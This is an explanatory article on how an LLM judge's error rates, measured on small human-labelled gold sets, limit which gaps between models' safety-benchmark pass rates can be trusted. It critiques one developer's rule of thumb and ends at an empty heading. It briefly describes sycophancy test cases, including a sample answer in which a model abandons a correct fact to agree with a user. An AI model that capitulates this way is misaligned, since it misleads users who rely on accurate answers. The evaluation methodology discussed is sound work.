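# How a judge's accuracy limits the differences a model comparison can detect

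## What a judged pass rate measures

A safety benchmark for language models is a set of prompts and a rule for grading the answers. Evaluators give a model the prompts, mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and report the share of acceptable ones, the pass rate. If the prompts ask for dangerous help, an answer passes when the model declines to give it. Some benchmarks publish the complement, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. Either way, each model gets one percentage, and readers rank the models by it. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) lists capability assessments and release decisions among the uses of such figures.

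Human grading is slow and expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes how researchers turned grading over to other language models as the volume of evaluations grew. Such a grader is called an autograder, LLM-as-a-judge or simply a judge. The judge's mistakes affect the pass rate, so a gap of several points between two models may come from the judge rather than the models. How large a gap must be to be credible depends on how often the judge errs, how many answers it graded, and how well its errors have been measured.

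*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a joint document from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, to use power analysis where possible when choosing the number of test items, and to report uncertainty. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the arithmetic is the same for both. Evaluators often do less than this guidance recommends. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes it as common to report raw judge scores with no correction or interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, describes the dominant habit as printing one number per model and declaring the higher one better.

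### Truth against verdict

If careful human labellers would accept 90 of a model's answers to 100 prompts, the model's true pass rate is 90%. Evaluators who rely on a judge measure the observed pass rate instead, which is the share of answers that the judge marks as passes.

Two properties of the judge link these rates. Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of truly passing answers that the judge marks as passes. Specificity, written q0, is the share of truly failing answers that the judge marks as failures. Let both be 0.92. Of the 90 good answers the judge then passes 0.92 × 90 = 82.8 and wrongly fails 7.2. Of the 10 bad answers it fails 9.2 and lets 0.8 through. (These are averages over many repetitions, hence the decimals.)

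| | Judge marks "pass" | Judge marks "fail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly passing | 82.8 | 7.2 | 90 |
| Truly failing | 0.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Total | 83.6 | 16.4 | 100 |

The judge's accuracy is the share of all answers it marks correctly, here 82.8 + 9.2 = 92 in 100, and the judge error is the remaining 8%. These errors lower the observed pass rate to 83.6%, which is 6.4 points below the model's true pass rate of 90%.

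The loss is 6.4 points rather than 8 because wrongly failed answers lower the rate while wrongly passed ones raise it, so the two partly cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether language models that recommend films, businesses and products name items that exist in the catalogue. Its judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, yet the reported rate moved by only 4.0 points. Those figures imply about 200 checked items, so the judge's 24 mistakes amount to an error rate of 12%, three times the shift in the reported rate.

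### From the true rate to the observed rate

The table's first column contains the general rule. Passes come from good answers that the judge recognises, a share q1 of the true rate, and from bad answers that it lets through, a share 1 − q0 of the rest:

p = q1 × true rate + (1 − q0) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

p = (1 − q0) + J × true rate, where J = q1 + q0 − 1.

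J is Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. In the example, J is 0.84 and the observed rate is 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.836, as in the table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents this relation between the true and observed rates as the classical one for misclassified data. Epidemiologists have long solved it for the true rate to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

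The judged pass rate rises linearly with the true pass rate. With this judge, a model whose every answer fails scores 8% and a model whose every answer passes scores 92%, so each point of true improvement raises the judged pass rate by 0.84 of a point.

The judge therefore overstates the pass rates of weak models and understates those of strong ones. At a true rate of 10%, the observed rate is 16.4%, because most answers are failing ones and the judge passes some of them by mistake. At 90%, the larger source of error is passing answers that the judge fails by mistake. The two kinds of mistake balance when the true rate equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 50% if sensitivity and specificity are equal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an unequal example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. That lenient judge overstates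 every true rate below 75% and understates every rate above it.

Real judges often have unequal sensitivity and specificity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of the same thing. The study estimated its sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. The formula then puts the balance point at about 20%, and the study found that correcting for the judge's errors changed rates near 20% by less than a percentage point. At lower rates the distortion is large relative to the true rate, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as about 5%. This judge's J of 0.839 is practically the same as that of the judge in the example. But J sets only the slope of the line, and its height depends on the split between sensitivity and specificity, so at a true rate of 90% this judge would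 report 79% and the other 84%.

Accuracy alone fixes neither. Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, compared two judges on 1,000 labelled answers, of which 83 were safety violations. One judge caught 47 of the violations and raised 69 false alarms. Its accuracy was 0.90, but its J was only 0.49, so it would show about half of any true change in the violation rate. The other caught 63 violations at the price of 133 false alarms, which gave it a lower accuracy, 0.85, and a higher J, 0.61. A judge that called every answer safe would have scored 91.7% for accuracy on the same answers, with a J of zero. (Collot and colleagues count a violation as the positive case. Swapping the labels swaps sensitivity with specificity and leaves J as it was.)

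### The gold set

Evaluators have to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a gold set, which some papers call a calibration set. It contains answers that have trusted human labels and that the judge also marks. The test items are the answers that only the judge marks, and the observed pass rate comes from these.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before they answer, provides a typical example of checking a judge against human labels. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of 6,920 responses matched an expected unsafe answer. Two people labelled 100 examples, and the judge agreed with one of them on 96% and the other on 95%. These accuracy figures are good, but they do not separate false positives from false negatives. The two annotators agreed with each other on 97%, so a few of the judge's apparent errors may be human errors. (Lee and colleagues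 assume that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol has resolved it.) The judge also returned no label for 5% of responses, which the benchmark counted as "false". This convention alone could lower the observed rate by up to five points, so it could affect the rate as much as the judge's errors do.

Error rates also vary with the judge, the prompt and the kind of material. In the study of recommenders, the same judge erred on 2.3% of MovieLens items and 21.8% of Amazon items, which is why the Network's guidance asks for a representative sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that rewording the prompt, switching the judge model or changing the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) can change results enough to flip rankings.

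### Sampling error and power

Even with a perfect judge, a pass rate on 100 prompts would be uncertain, because those prompts are a sample of the many that the benchmark could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about a model's safety usually concern the wider population. A different sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different score, and this variation is called sampling error.

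The standard error of a proportion measures the typical size of its sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of test items. For 90 passes in 100, the standard error is 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate, from 84.1% to 95.9%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate. The formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For 100 passes in 100, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of two alternatives in Chandrahas's library, runs from 96.3% to 100%.

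When two models are truly equal, a test at the 5% level declares a difference in only 5% of repetitions. The test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a design detects with a stated power, by convention 80%. In Miller's worked example, where the question-by-question difference between two models' scores is assumed to have a variance of 1/9, detecting a three-point gap with 80% power takes about 969 questions. With only 100 pass-or-fail answers from each model, on separately drawn prompts and with perfect grading, if one model truly passes 90% of the time, the other's true pass rate must be as low as about 75% for the test to detect the difference with 80% power.

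### Three sources of doubt

Miller's formulas don't account for grading errors. With the judge from the example, an observed rate of 83.6% on 100 answers has a 95% interval from about 76% to 91%, which contains the true 90% only because it is so wide. On 1,000 answers the interval runs from 81.3% to 85.9%, which excludes 90%, and on 10,000 it narrows further around the wrong rate. Lee and colleagues simulated the lenient judge described above on 1,000 test items, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. Messing likewise finds that standard intervals, which ignore variation from the choice of judge and prompt, do worse as the data grow.

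Adding more prompts therefore reduces sampling error but not the distortion caused by the judge's errors. A better judge reduces that distortion. Inverting the formula for p can also reduce it, but this requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which evaluators know only from the gold set.

The remaining source of doubt is the small number of gold labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports 95 agreements in 100 for one annotator. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 89% to 98%, so the judge's long-run error could be as low as 2% or as high as 11%. Sensitivity and specificity are harder to estimate because each uses only part of the gold set. If evaluators hand-labelled all 100 answers in the example, specificity would be estimated from only the ten that truly fail, and changing one verdict among them would move the estimate by ten points. The study of recommenders had to estimate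 specificity on MovieLens from only three labelled items outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected MovieLens rates were below zero. Running the judge on more answers cannot make up for having too few gold labels. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, once the supply of test items is unlimited, more gold labels are the only additional data that can narrow the corrected interval.

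## An eight-point rule from a judge that is 92% accurate

claude-evals, one developer's portfolio project, is a safety suite that tests language models for sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disputes it), badly calibrated refusals, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards). Claude Opus 4.7 grades the answers. In an undated account of version 0.2, the developer argues that a pass rate means little until readers know how accurate the judge is, so he made a small gold set for each test.

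The sycophancy set has 12 prepared answers, which he labelled by hand. In one of them the model rechecks that 17 × 23 is 391 and stands by it, which is a pass. In another it thanks the user for the correction and agrees that the square root of 144 is 14, which is a failure. Two more answers hedge: they disagree politely but stay vague on the fact in dispute. He labelled these as failures too. Comparing his labels with the judge's verdicts gave these counts:

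| Test | Passing answers marked "pass" | Passing answers marked "fail" | Failing answers marked "fail" | Failing answers marked "pass" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 92% |
| Refusal calibration | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 91% |
| Jailbreak | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

(The sycophancy row has six passing and six failing answers, although his description of the set implies five and seven.)

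The judge agreed with 11 of the 12 sycophancy labels, or 92%. The developer subtracts this from 100% and infers that two pass rates less than 8 points apart "are not distinguishable at this judge fidelity".

The eight-point rule is a developer's heuristic, and he gives no derivation for it, though he deserves credit for publishing the judge's errors next to the scores. He acknowledges that the 92% is very uncertain because it comes from only twelve labels, but the rule is worth testing as if the figure were exact. On the jailbreak test, the judge made no mistakes, so subtracting its accuracy from 100% puts the limit at zero. Under the rule, a gap of a single answer would then count as a real difference between models, even though sampling error alone could produce it.

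### How the judge's mistakes enter a gap

False passes raise the observed pass rate and false failures lower it, so for any model

observed rate = true rate + share of false passes − share of false failures,

where both shares are of all the model's answers. Subtracting one model's equation from another's gives

observed gap = true gap + (error in A's rate) − (error in B's rate).

The judge error e is the sum of the shares of the two kinds of mistake, and the error in a model's rate is the difference between those shares. The rate can therefore be off by at most e in either direction, and by the full e only when all the mistakes are of one kind. In the gap between two models' rates, the errors may cancel or add up, depending on whether the judge errs in the same way on both models' answers. A single accuracy figure does not measure this.

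### When the judge errs at the same rates on both models

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on both models' answers. The observed rate is then (1 − q0) + J × true rate for each model, with the same q0 and the same J. The constant drops out of the subtraction, which leaves

observed gap = J × true gap.

On its gold set, the sycophancy judge had a sensitivity of 5/6 and a specificity of 6/6, so J is 5/6. Suppose one model truly passes 90% of the time and another 84%. The judge would report 75% and 70%. It wrongly fails 15% of the first model's answers and 14% of the second's. These are its only mistakes, so they mostly cancel when the two rates are compared, and the gap is off by only one point. Readers who follow the eight-point rule would dismiss the observed gap of five points, although the true gap is six.

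Under these conditions, an evaluator can detect even a small gap with enough test items. A true gap of 1.2 points, for example, becomes an observed gap of one point. The developer also writes that scores from a judge with 70% accuracy are essentially noise. But if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, J is 0.4 and a ten-point gap appears as four points, which is still a signal, though a weak one.

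Epidemiologists worked this out for comparisons of disease rates. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives the formula, using a disease's prevalence in New York and Chicago as the example. If a survey misses 10% of the sick and wrongly counts 10% of the healthy as sick, the difference between the cities shrinks to 80% of its true size. The city with more disease still has the higher apparent rate if each kind of error stays below 50%, though any J above zero is enough. Gullen and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring because such errors make a comparison conservative, but they add that sampling variation can still make an observed difference larger than the true one.

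Irwin Bross studied the effect on significance tests earlier still, in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 tables* (1954). A two-by-two table for a model comparison has a row for each model, a column for passes and a column for failures. The usual test, the chi-square test, assumes that every answer is in the right column. Bross showed that when mistakes occur at the same rates in both rows, the test remains valid but loses power. Two models with equal true pass rates also have equal observed rates, so the test still declares a false difference in only 5% of repetitions. But the mistakes shrink true differences, so the test detects them less often.

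Grading errors can greatly reduce a test's power. With perfect grading and 490 separately drawn prompts for each model, a test at the 5% level has about 80% power to detect the gap between 90% and 84%. When the sycophancy judge grades the same answers, the measured rates become 75% and 70%, and power falls to about 42%. Restoring 80% power takes about 1,250 prompts for each model.

Gullen and colleagues suggested that an investigator who knows the error rates can avoid the larger sample by calculating the true rates from the observed ones and applying the ordinary test to those. This does not recover the lost power, because dividing the observed gap by J restores its size but enlarges the sampling error by the same factor.

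Some evidence suggests that language-model judges can distort scores while keeping the order of models mostly correct. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compared several judges' scores for nine models with human scores. Even the best judges differed from the humans by up to five points. Yet two judges with much weaker agreement, including the small model Mistral 7B, ranked the nine models almost exactly as the humans did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 (1 means an identical order). A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a judge can order close pairs correctly, however, and most of the judges had trouble telling the poorer models apart.

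### When the mistakes fall unevenly

In his list of difficult answers, the developer reports that most judges lean towards passing hedged answers, which his rubric fails. He also warns that a bad judge may mistake a warm correction for capitulation and penalise the model for it. If one model tends to hedge and another tends to be warm, the same judge could therefore make different mistakes on each.

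Suppose that models A and B each give 120 answers, of which 100 truly pass and 20 truly fail. All of B's failures are hedged answers, and A's are outright capitulations, which the judge always catches. The observed rates then depend on the judge as follows:

| Judge's mistakes | Model A | Model B | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 points |
| Passes 10 of B's hedged answers | 83.3% | 91.7% | 8.3 points |
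| Also fails 10 of A's warm but correct answers | 75.0% | 91.7% | 16.7 points |

The middle row shows the case that the eight-point rule describes. The judge errs in only one direction, here by passing bad answers, so each model's rate is too high by between zero and e. The errors in two models' rates can therefore differ by at most e, which is 8.3 points for a judge that errs on one answer in twelve. The same limit applies if the judge makes only false failures, as the sycophancy judge did on its gold set. Errors in mainly one direction are plausible. Bross noted that doctors tend to miss cases of some diseases, while for others they may mistake a different disease for the one under study.

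But the limit of e requires that the judge's error rate be no higher than e on *each* model's answers, not just on average over both. If the judge passed all 20 of B's hedged answers and made no other mistake, B would score 100% and A 83.3%, and the 16.7-point gap would be entirely false. The judge would still have marked 220 of the 240 answers correctly, an accuracy of 92%, because it made only 20 mistakes, all in B's favor. A gold set that mixes answers from several models gives only this kind of average. The claude-evals set consists of prepared answers, so its 92% neither gives the judge's average accuracy on the models under test nor caps its error on each of them.

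In the last row of the table, the judge is 92% accurate on both A's answers and B's, but its mistakes lower A's rate by e and raise B's by e. The error in the gap is then 2e, or 16.7 points, which is the largest it can be when nothing constrains how the mistakes differ between A and B. This limit also holds if e is only the judge's average error rate across two equally large sets of answers, because the two error rates still add up to 2e.

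Suppose a judge scores model B ten points above model A and errs on at most one in twelve of each model's answers. If its errors are all false passes or all false failures, B is truly better by at least 1.7 points. If it can make both kinds of error, B could be better by as much as 26.7 points or worse by as much as 6.7, so the judged gap doesn't establish which model is better. The range is somewhat narrower for strong models, because a judge cannot wrongly pass more answers than truly fail. When both models truly pass 95% of the time, false passes can raise B's rate by at most 5 points and false failures can lower A's by at most 8.3, so the judge's errors can create a gap of at most 13.3 points.

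These are worst cases, but far smaller differences in error rates can also spoil a comparison. *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* (Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues, 1980) warns that power can change dramatically if sensitivity and specificity vary even slightly with the true rate. For the two models with true rates of 90% and 84%, the observed gap is five points when the judge's sensitivity is 5/6 on both. If its sensitivity is five percentage points lower on the better model's answers only, that model's observed rate falls from 75% to 70.5% and the gap shrinks to half a point. A slightly larger drop in sensitivity would reverse the ranking.

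Which error rate matters more depends on which kind of answer is more common. For two models with the same true rate, the size of the false gap is

true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity.

At a true rate of 90%, a five-point difference in sensitivity alone creates a false gap of 4.5 points, and a five-point difference in specificity alone creates one of half a point. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, studied error rates from medical screening and found that most of the bias came from false-positive rates, especially the difference in those rates between the two groups. This makes sense because most people screened are healthy, so mistakes about them have the most effect. For the same reason, false failures are the main concern in a safety benchmark that most answers pass.

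A judge's preference for its own answers is one possible cause of unequal error rates. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) lists it among the biases that can distort model comparisons. It is a concern whenever claude-evals compares a Claude model with another company's, because the judge is also a Claude model. The developer added an option to use a different judge but had not yet benchmarked one.

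### The judge error depends on the mix of answers

The calculations so far have mostly taken the judge error to be one in twelve. That figure comes from a gold set in which half the answers pass, and it changes with the share of passing answers even when the judge does not:

judge error = true rate × (1 − q1) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − q0).

The sycophancy judge missed one of six passing answers and no failing ones. If 90% of a model's answers truly pass, it errs on 0.9 × 1/6 = 15% of them, nearly twice the error on the gold set. So even where the judge errs in one direction only, the limit for two models near 90% is 15 points rather than 8. The refusal judge has the opposite pattern, since its one mistake was a false pass among five failing answers:

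| Share of answers that truly pass | Error of the sycophancy judge | Error of the refusal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 15% | 2% |

These judges had nearly the same accuracy on their gold sets, 92% and 91%, but on a strong model's answers one would make more than seven times as many mistakes as the other. Their values of J, 0.83 and 0.80, are the same in every row.

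The developer illustrates his rule with a model that scores 90% on the sycophancy test, but that score does not fit his confusion matrix. With a sensitivity of 5/6 and no false passes, the judge would give a perfect model 83.3% on average. If a long test produced 90%, the judge's sensitivity on those answers would have to be at least 90%, and the 5/6 estimate from six passing gold answers would be too low.

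The rule also depends on the mix of passing and failing answers in the gold set. If the developer had included twelve failing answers instead of six, and the judge had caught them all, its accuracy would have been 17 in 18, or 94%. The limit would have dropped from about 8 points to about 6 with no improvement in the judge. J would have stayed at 5/6. Sensitivity is calculated only from passing answers and specificity only from failing answers, so adding more of either kind leaves both unchanged on average. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity and equals (J + 1)/2.

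Besides the safety example, the paper compares two judges that checked whether answers kept to a required format. Their accuracies were 0.84 and 0.83, but their J values were only 0.20 and 0.225, so either judge would show a true ten-point gap as roughly two points.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 comparisons of five models, each with three candidate judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the models best in 75% of comparisons, against 68% for choosing by plain accuracy. The advantage may be a different size in practice, because the simulation drew error rates at random between 0 and 1, which made half of the judges worse than chance. It also assumed that each judge had the same error rates on all five models, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation.

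J therefore doesn't depend on how many answers pass, but it can still change with the kind of answers being judged. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, make a similar distinction for medical tests. The chance that a positive result is correct changes with how common the disease is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay constant. But sensitivity and specificity may also differ between groups. In breast-cancer screening, for example, tissue changes with age, and the error rates of mammography may change with it. For a sycophancy judge, the groups could be hedged answers and outright capitulations. The judge's perfect specificity in claude-evals was measured mostly on clear capitulations, and only two hedged answers tested how it would treat a model that fails by being vague.

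## What twelve gold labels say about a judge

The eight-point rule is based on the sycophancy judge being 92% accurate, because the judge marked eleven of its twelve gold answers correctly. Judges with quite different error rates could have produced that count. A judge that errs on only 1% of all answers makes at least one mistake in twelve about 11% of the time, and one that errs on 30% gets eleven or more right about 9% of the time.

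### The range of accuracies behind eleven in twelve

If the gold answers are an independent random sample of the answers the judge will grade, the number of correct verdicts follows a binomial distribution. For a judge with true accuracy a, the probability of eleven or more correct verdicts in twelve is

12 × a¹¹ × (1 − a) + a¹².

The exact 95% interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, runs from 61.5% to 99.8%. A judge with 61.5% accuracy would have a 2.5% chance of getting eleven or more of the twelve verdicts right, and one with 99.8% accuracy would have the same chance of getting eleven or fewer right. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower, from 64.6% to 98.5%. The developer's limit could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 38.5 points. At 38.5 points, the comparison could not distinguish a model that scores 90% from one that scores 52%.

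With eleven of twelve verdicts correct, the textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 76% to 107%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed, but twelve is a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the upper end passes 100% whenever the share of mistakes is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). For twelve labels that threshold is 24%, so ten correct verdicts also give an upper end above 100%. With twelve correct, the interval is the single point 100%.

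A judge with a true accuracy of 92% marks all twelve answers correctly 37% of the time, and the interval then excludes 92%. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains this judge's true accuracy only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in larger samples. They simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 1. Even at 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to estimate its variability, also did badly. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. They accept that the normal formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and work at least as well at that size.

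The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the accuracy before seeing any labels. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally likely, eleven correct verdicts in twelve give a 95% interval from 64% to 98%. They also give a 13% probability that the accuracy is below 75%, and a 70% probability that the judge errs on more than one answer in twelve. Someone who already trusted the judge would choose a different prior and get lower probabilities, and with only twelve labels the choice of prior affects the results a good deal.

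### Six labels for each kind of error

The estimates of sensitivity and specificity each use only about half of the gold set. The sycophancy judge correctly labelled five of six passing answers, so the exact interval for its sensitivity runs from 36% to 99.6%. It correctly labelled all six failing answers, so the exact interval for its specificity runs from 54% to 100%.

A Youden's J of exactly zero is implausible, although the separate intervals for sensitivity and specificity do not exclude it. If both were at their lower limits, J would be about −0.1, but that would require bad luck on both halves of the gold set at once. If the judge had given out its five passes at random among the twelve answers, the chance of all five landing on the six good ones would have been 6 in 792, or 0.8%.

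A better interval treats J as a difference between two proportions: the share of good answers that the judge passes, minus the share of bad answers that it passes. Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's hybrid score interval (1998) as a method for such differences that beats the normal formula. It combines the Wilson limits of the two shares. The Wilson lower limit for five in six is 0.397 below the observed share, and the upper limit for zero in six is 0.390 above it, so the lower limit for J is

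0.833 − √(0.397² + 0.390²) = 0.28.

The upper limit is 0.97. If the judge errs at the same rates on both models, an observed gap of 5 points could reflect a true gap of 5 points or 18, before accounting for sampling error in the pass rates.

One of the twelve labels may be wrong, because the developer's description implies five passing and seven failing answers, while the results file lists six of each. If the file wrongly lists a failing answer as a pass, that answer may be the one behind the judge's only recorded mistake, in which case the judge's verdict was correct. Its accuracy would then be 100%, and the developer's rule would put the limit at zero points. If the judge did fail one of five passing answers, its sensitivity would be 4/5, with an interval from 28% to 99.5%. The published counts fit both readings, so only the individual labels could show which is right.

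### What a perfect score proves

The jailbreak judge made no mistakes on its eight gold answers. A judge with accuracy a gets n answers in a row right with probability aⁿ, so the exact interval's lower limit for a faultless sample is the solution of

aⁿ = 0.025.

This gives 63% for eight answers and 74% for twelve. A judge could therefore score perfectly on eight labels and still get more than a third of its verdicts wrong.

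Evaluators who only want to claim that a judge is *better* than some level can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The number of faultless labels they need is then

n = ln 0.05 / ln a,

rounded up. It takes 29 to claim an accuracy above 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. A single mistake makes the claim more expensive: with one wrong verdict, an evaluator needs 46 labels instead of 29 to claim more than 90%.

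claude-evals also has an automatic check, which reports a failure if a judge's accuracy on any gold set falls below 75%. On twelve answers, a judge passes with nine or more correct. The developer considers a judge with 70% accuracy useless, yet such a judge would pass 49% of the time. A judge that is 80% accurate would fail about 21% of the time. On the eight jailbreak answers, where six correct verdicts are enough, a judge that tosses a coin would pass about one time in seven.

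The developer himself would want 50 labels per test for serious work. With 50, a judge of 70% accuracy would still pass the check 22% of the time, and with 200 about 7%. The intervals narrow as follows when the observed accuracy is 92%, or as near to it as the count allows:

| Gold labels | Correct | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Judge error (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 61.5% to 99.8% | 64.6% to 98.5% | 0.2% to 38.5% |
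| 50 | 46 | 80.8% to 97.8% | 81.2% to 96.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| 200 | 184 | 87.3% to 95.4% | 87.4% to 95.0% | 4.6% to 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 90.1% to 93.6% | 90.2% to 93.5% | 6.4% to 9.9% |

Fifty labels would rule out the worst judges, but the judge's error rate could still be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Halving the width of that interval takes roughly four times as many labels.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 test items or, when it corrects for a judge's errors, fewer than 15 human labels. All three claude-evals gold sets have fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo describes the cutoff as only loosely based on simulations, so results don't suddenly become reliable at 15 labels. For a single pass rate on 15 to 100 items, the package uses the Wilson interval.

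### Picked answers and live answers

Every interval so far assumes that the gold answers are a random sample of what the judge will grade. But the developer chose the claude-evals answers to cover both clear and difficult cases. Two of the twelve are hedged because of that choice, so their share doesn't measure how often any model hedges.

Suppose a judge is right on 99% of clear answers and 60% of hedged ones. Its expected accuracy is 92.5% on a gold set with ten clear answers and two hedged ones. Its accuracy is 98.2% on answers from a model that hedges 2% of the time, and 79.5% on answers from a model that hedges half the time. Adding a thousand gold answers in the original proportions would give a very precise estimate of 92.5%, which is wrong for both models.

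Picked answers may also be less independent than the binomial formula assumes. If a judge treats all warm corrections alike, a second one in the gold set adds little information. The developer lists four types of answer, so his twelve labels may provide little more evidence than four would. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which benchmark questions come in related groups, and found that intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value too rarely.

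The remedy is to draw gold answers at random from the responses the judge has graded. Arawjo's package includes a command that does this, and it also checks whether the labelled items look representative of the rest.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, checked its judges against human labels on real responses. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, marked the same 3,000 responses. One of the paper's authors then labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, without seeing the verdicts or which model had answered. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%.

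DeepSeek's agreement with the human is almost the same as eleven in twelve, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.83 in both cases. But the 504 labels describe real responses, and they fix DeepSeek's agreement rate to within about three points either way. Where the judges disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to reject answers and Claude tended to accept them. Switching to Claude raised the reported scores by four to fifteen points, although the study's significant comparisons kept their direction.

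High agreement doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, uncorrected judge scores produced fewer false differences when kappa was higher, but they still produced some.

### When labellers could reasonably disagree

One person labelled the claude-evals gold set. Another careful labeller might pass the two hedged answers that his rubric fails, because the model never gave in. The judge made no false passes, so it must have failed both. If the second labeller's view counted as correct, those two verdicts would become mistakes. The judge's accuracy would fall from 92% to 75%, the same as the automatic check's, and its sensitivity would drop to 5/8.

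The developer acknowledges that his agreement with the judge shows that the judge follows his rubric, but not whether the rubric captures what other people mean by sycophancy. He recommends several labellers for any serious evaluation. A larger gold set from the same labeller would only measure agreement with his rubric more precisely.

Averaging several people's labels may not be enough either. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a single rater may find more than one label reasonable. Most labelling tasks still make raters choose one. If half the raters pass a hedged answer and half fail it, each rater may be sure of their verdict, or all of them may find both verdicts reasonable and choose arbitrarily. The labels are the same in both cases. They prove that no analysis of such labels alone can recover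 what raters considered acceptable, unless the instructions say how to resolve every such case.

A judge may resolve doubtful cases differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues asked language models both for a single label and for every label that could reasonably apply. When the models chose the negative label for a summary's fluency, one also accepted the positive label about 10% of the time, and another did so 53% of the time. Two judges can therefore match human choices equally well but differ widely in which labels they accept.

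Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced human choices could give results up to 31% worse than choosing it by agreement on all acceptable labels. An earlier version of the paper reports that one such choice in the fluency task added 28 points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. That share is the same kind of figure as a pass rate, and a 28-point error would be far larger than an eight-point limit.

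These results depend on an assumption about how often raters would have accepted a second label, because the datasets contained only forced human choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values based on how the language models behaved. The 31% loss is the largest they found, and the loss can be much smaller where people and judges resolve doubtful cases in similar ways.

The paper first recommends writing instructions that settle doubtful cases in advance, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". The developer's rule that hedged answers fail does something similar and makes his labels more consistent, but it can't make other people accept the rule. Where instructions can't settle everything, the paper recommends asking raters for every acceptable label. In its experiments, collecting both kinds of label for 100 items was almost as good as having the full information for all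 items.

Another approach uses human disagreement as the standard for a judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's labels and the judge's with those of the remaining people. The judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for the higher cost of human labelling. On nine of the ten datasets examined, at least one language model passed. The test cannot be run with a single labeller, because there are no other people's labels to compare with.

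### What a tiny gold set is good for

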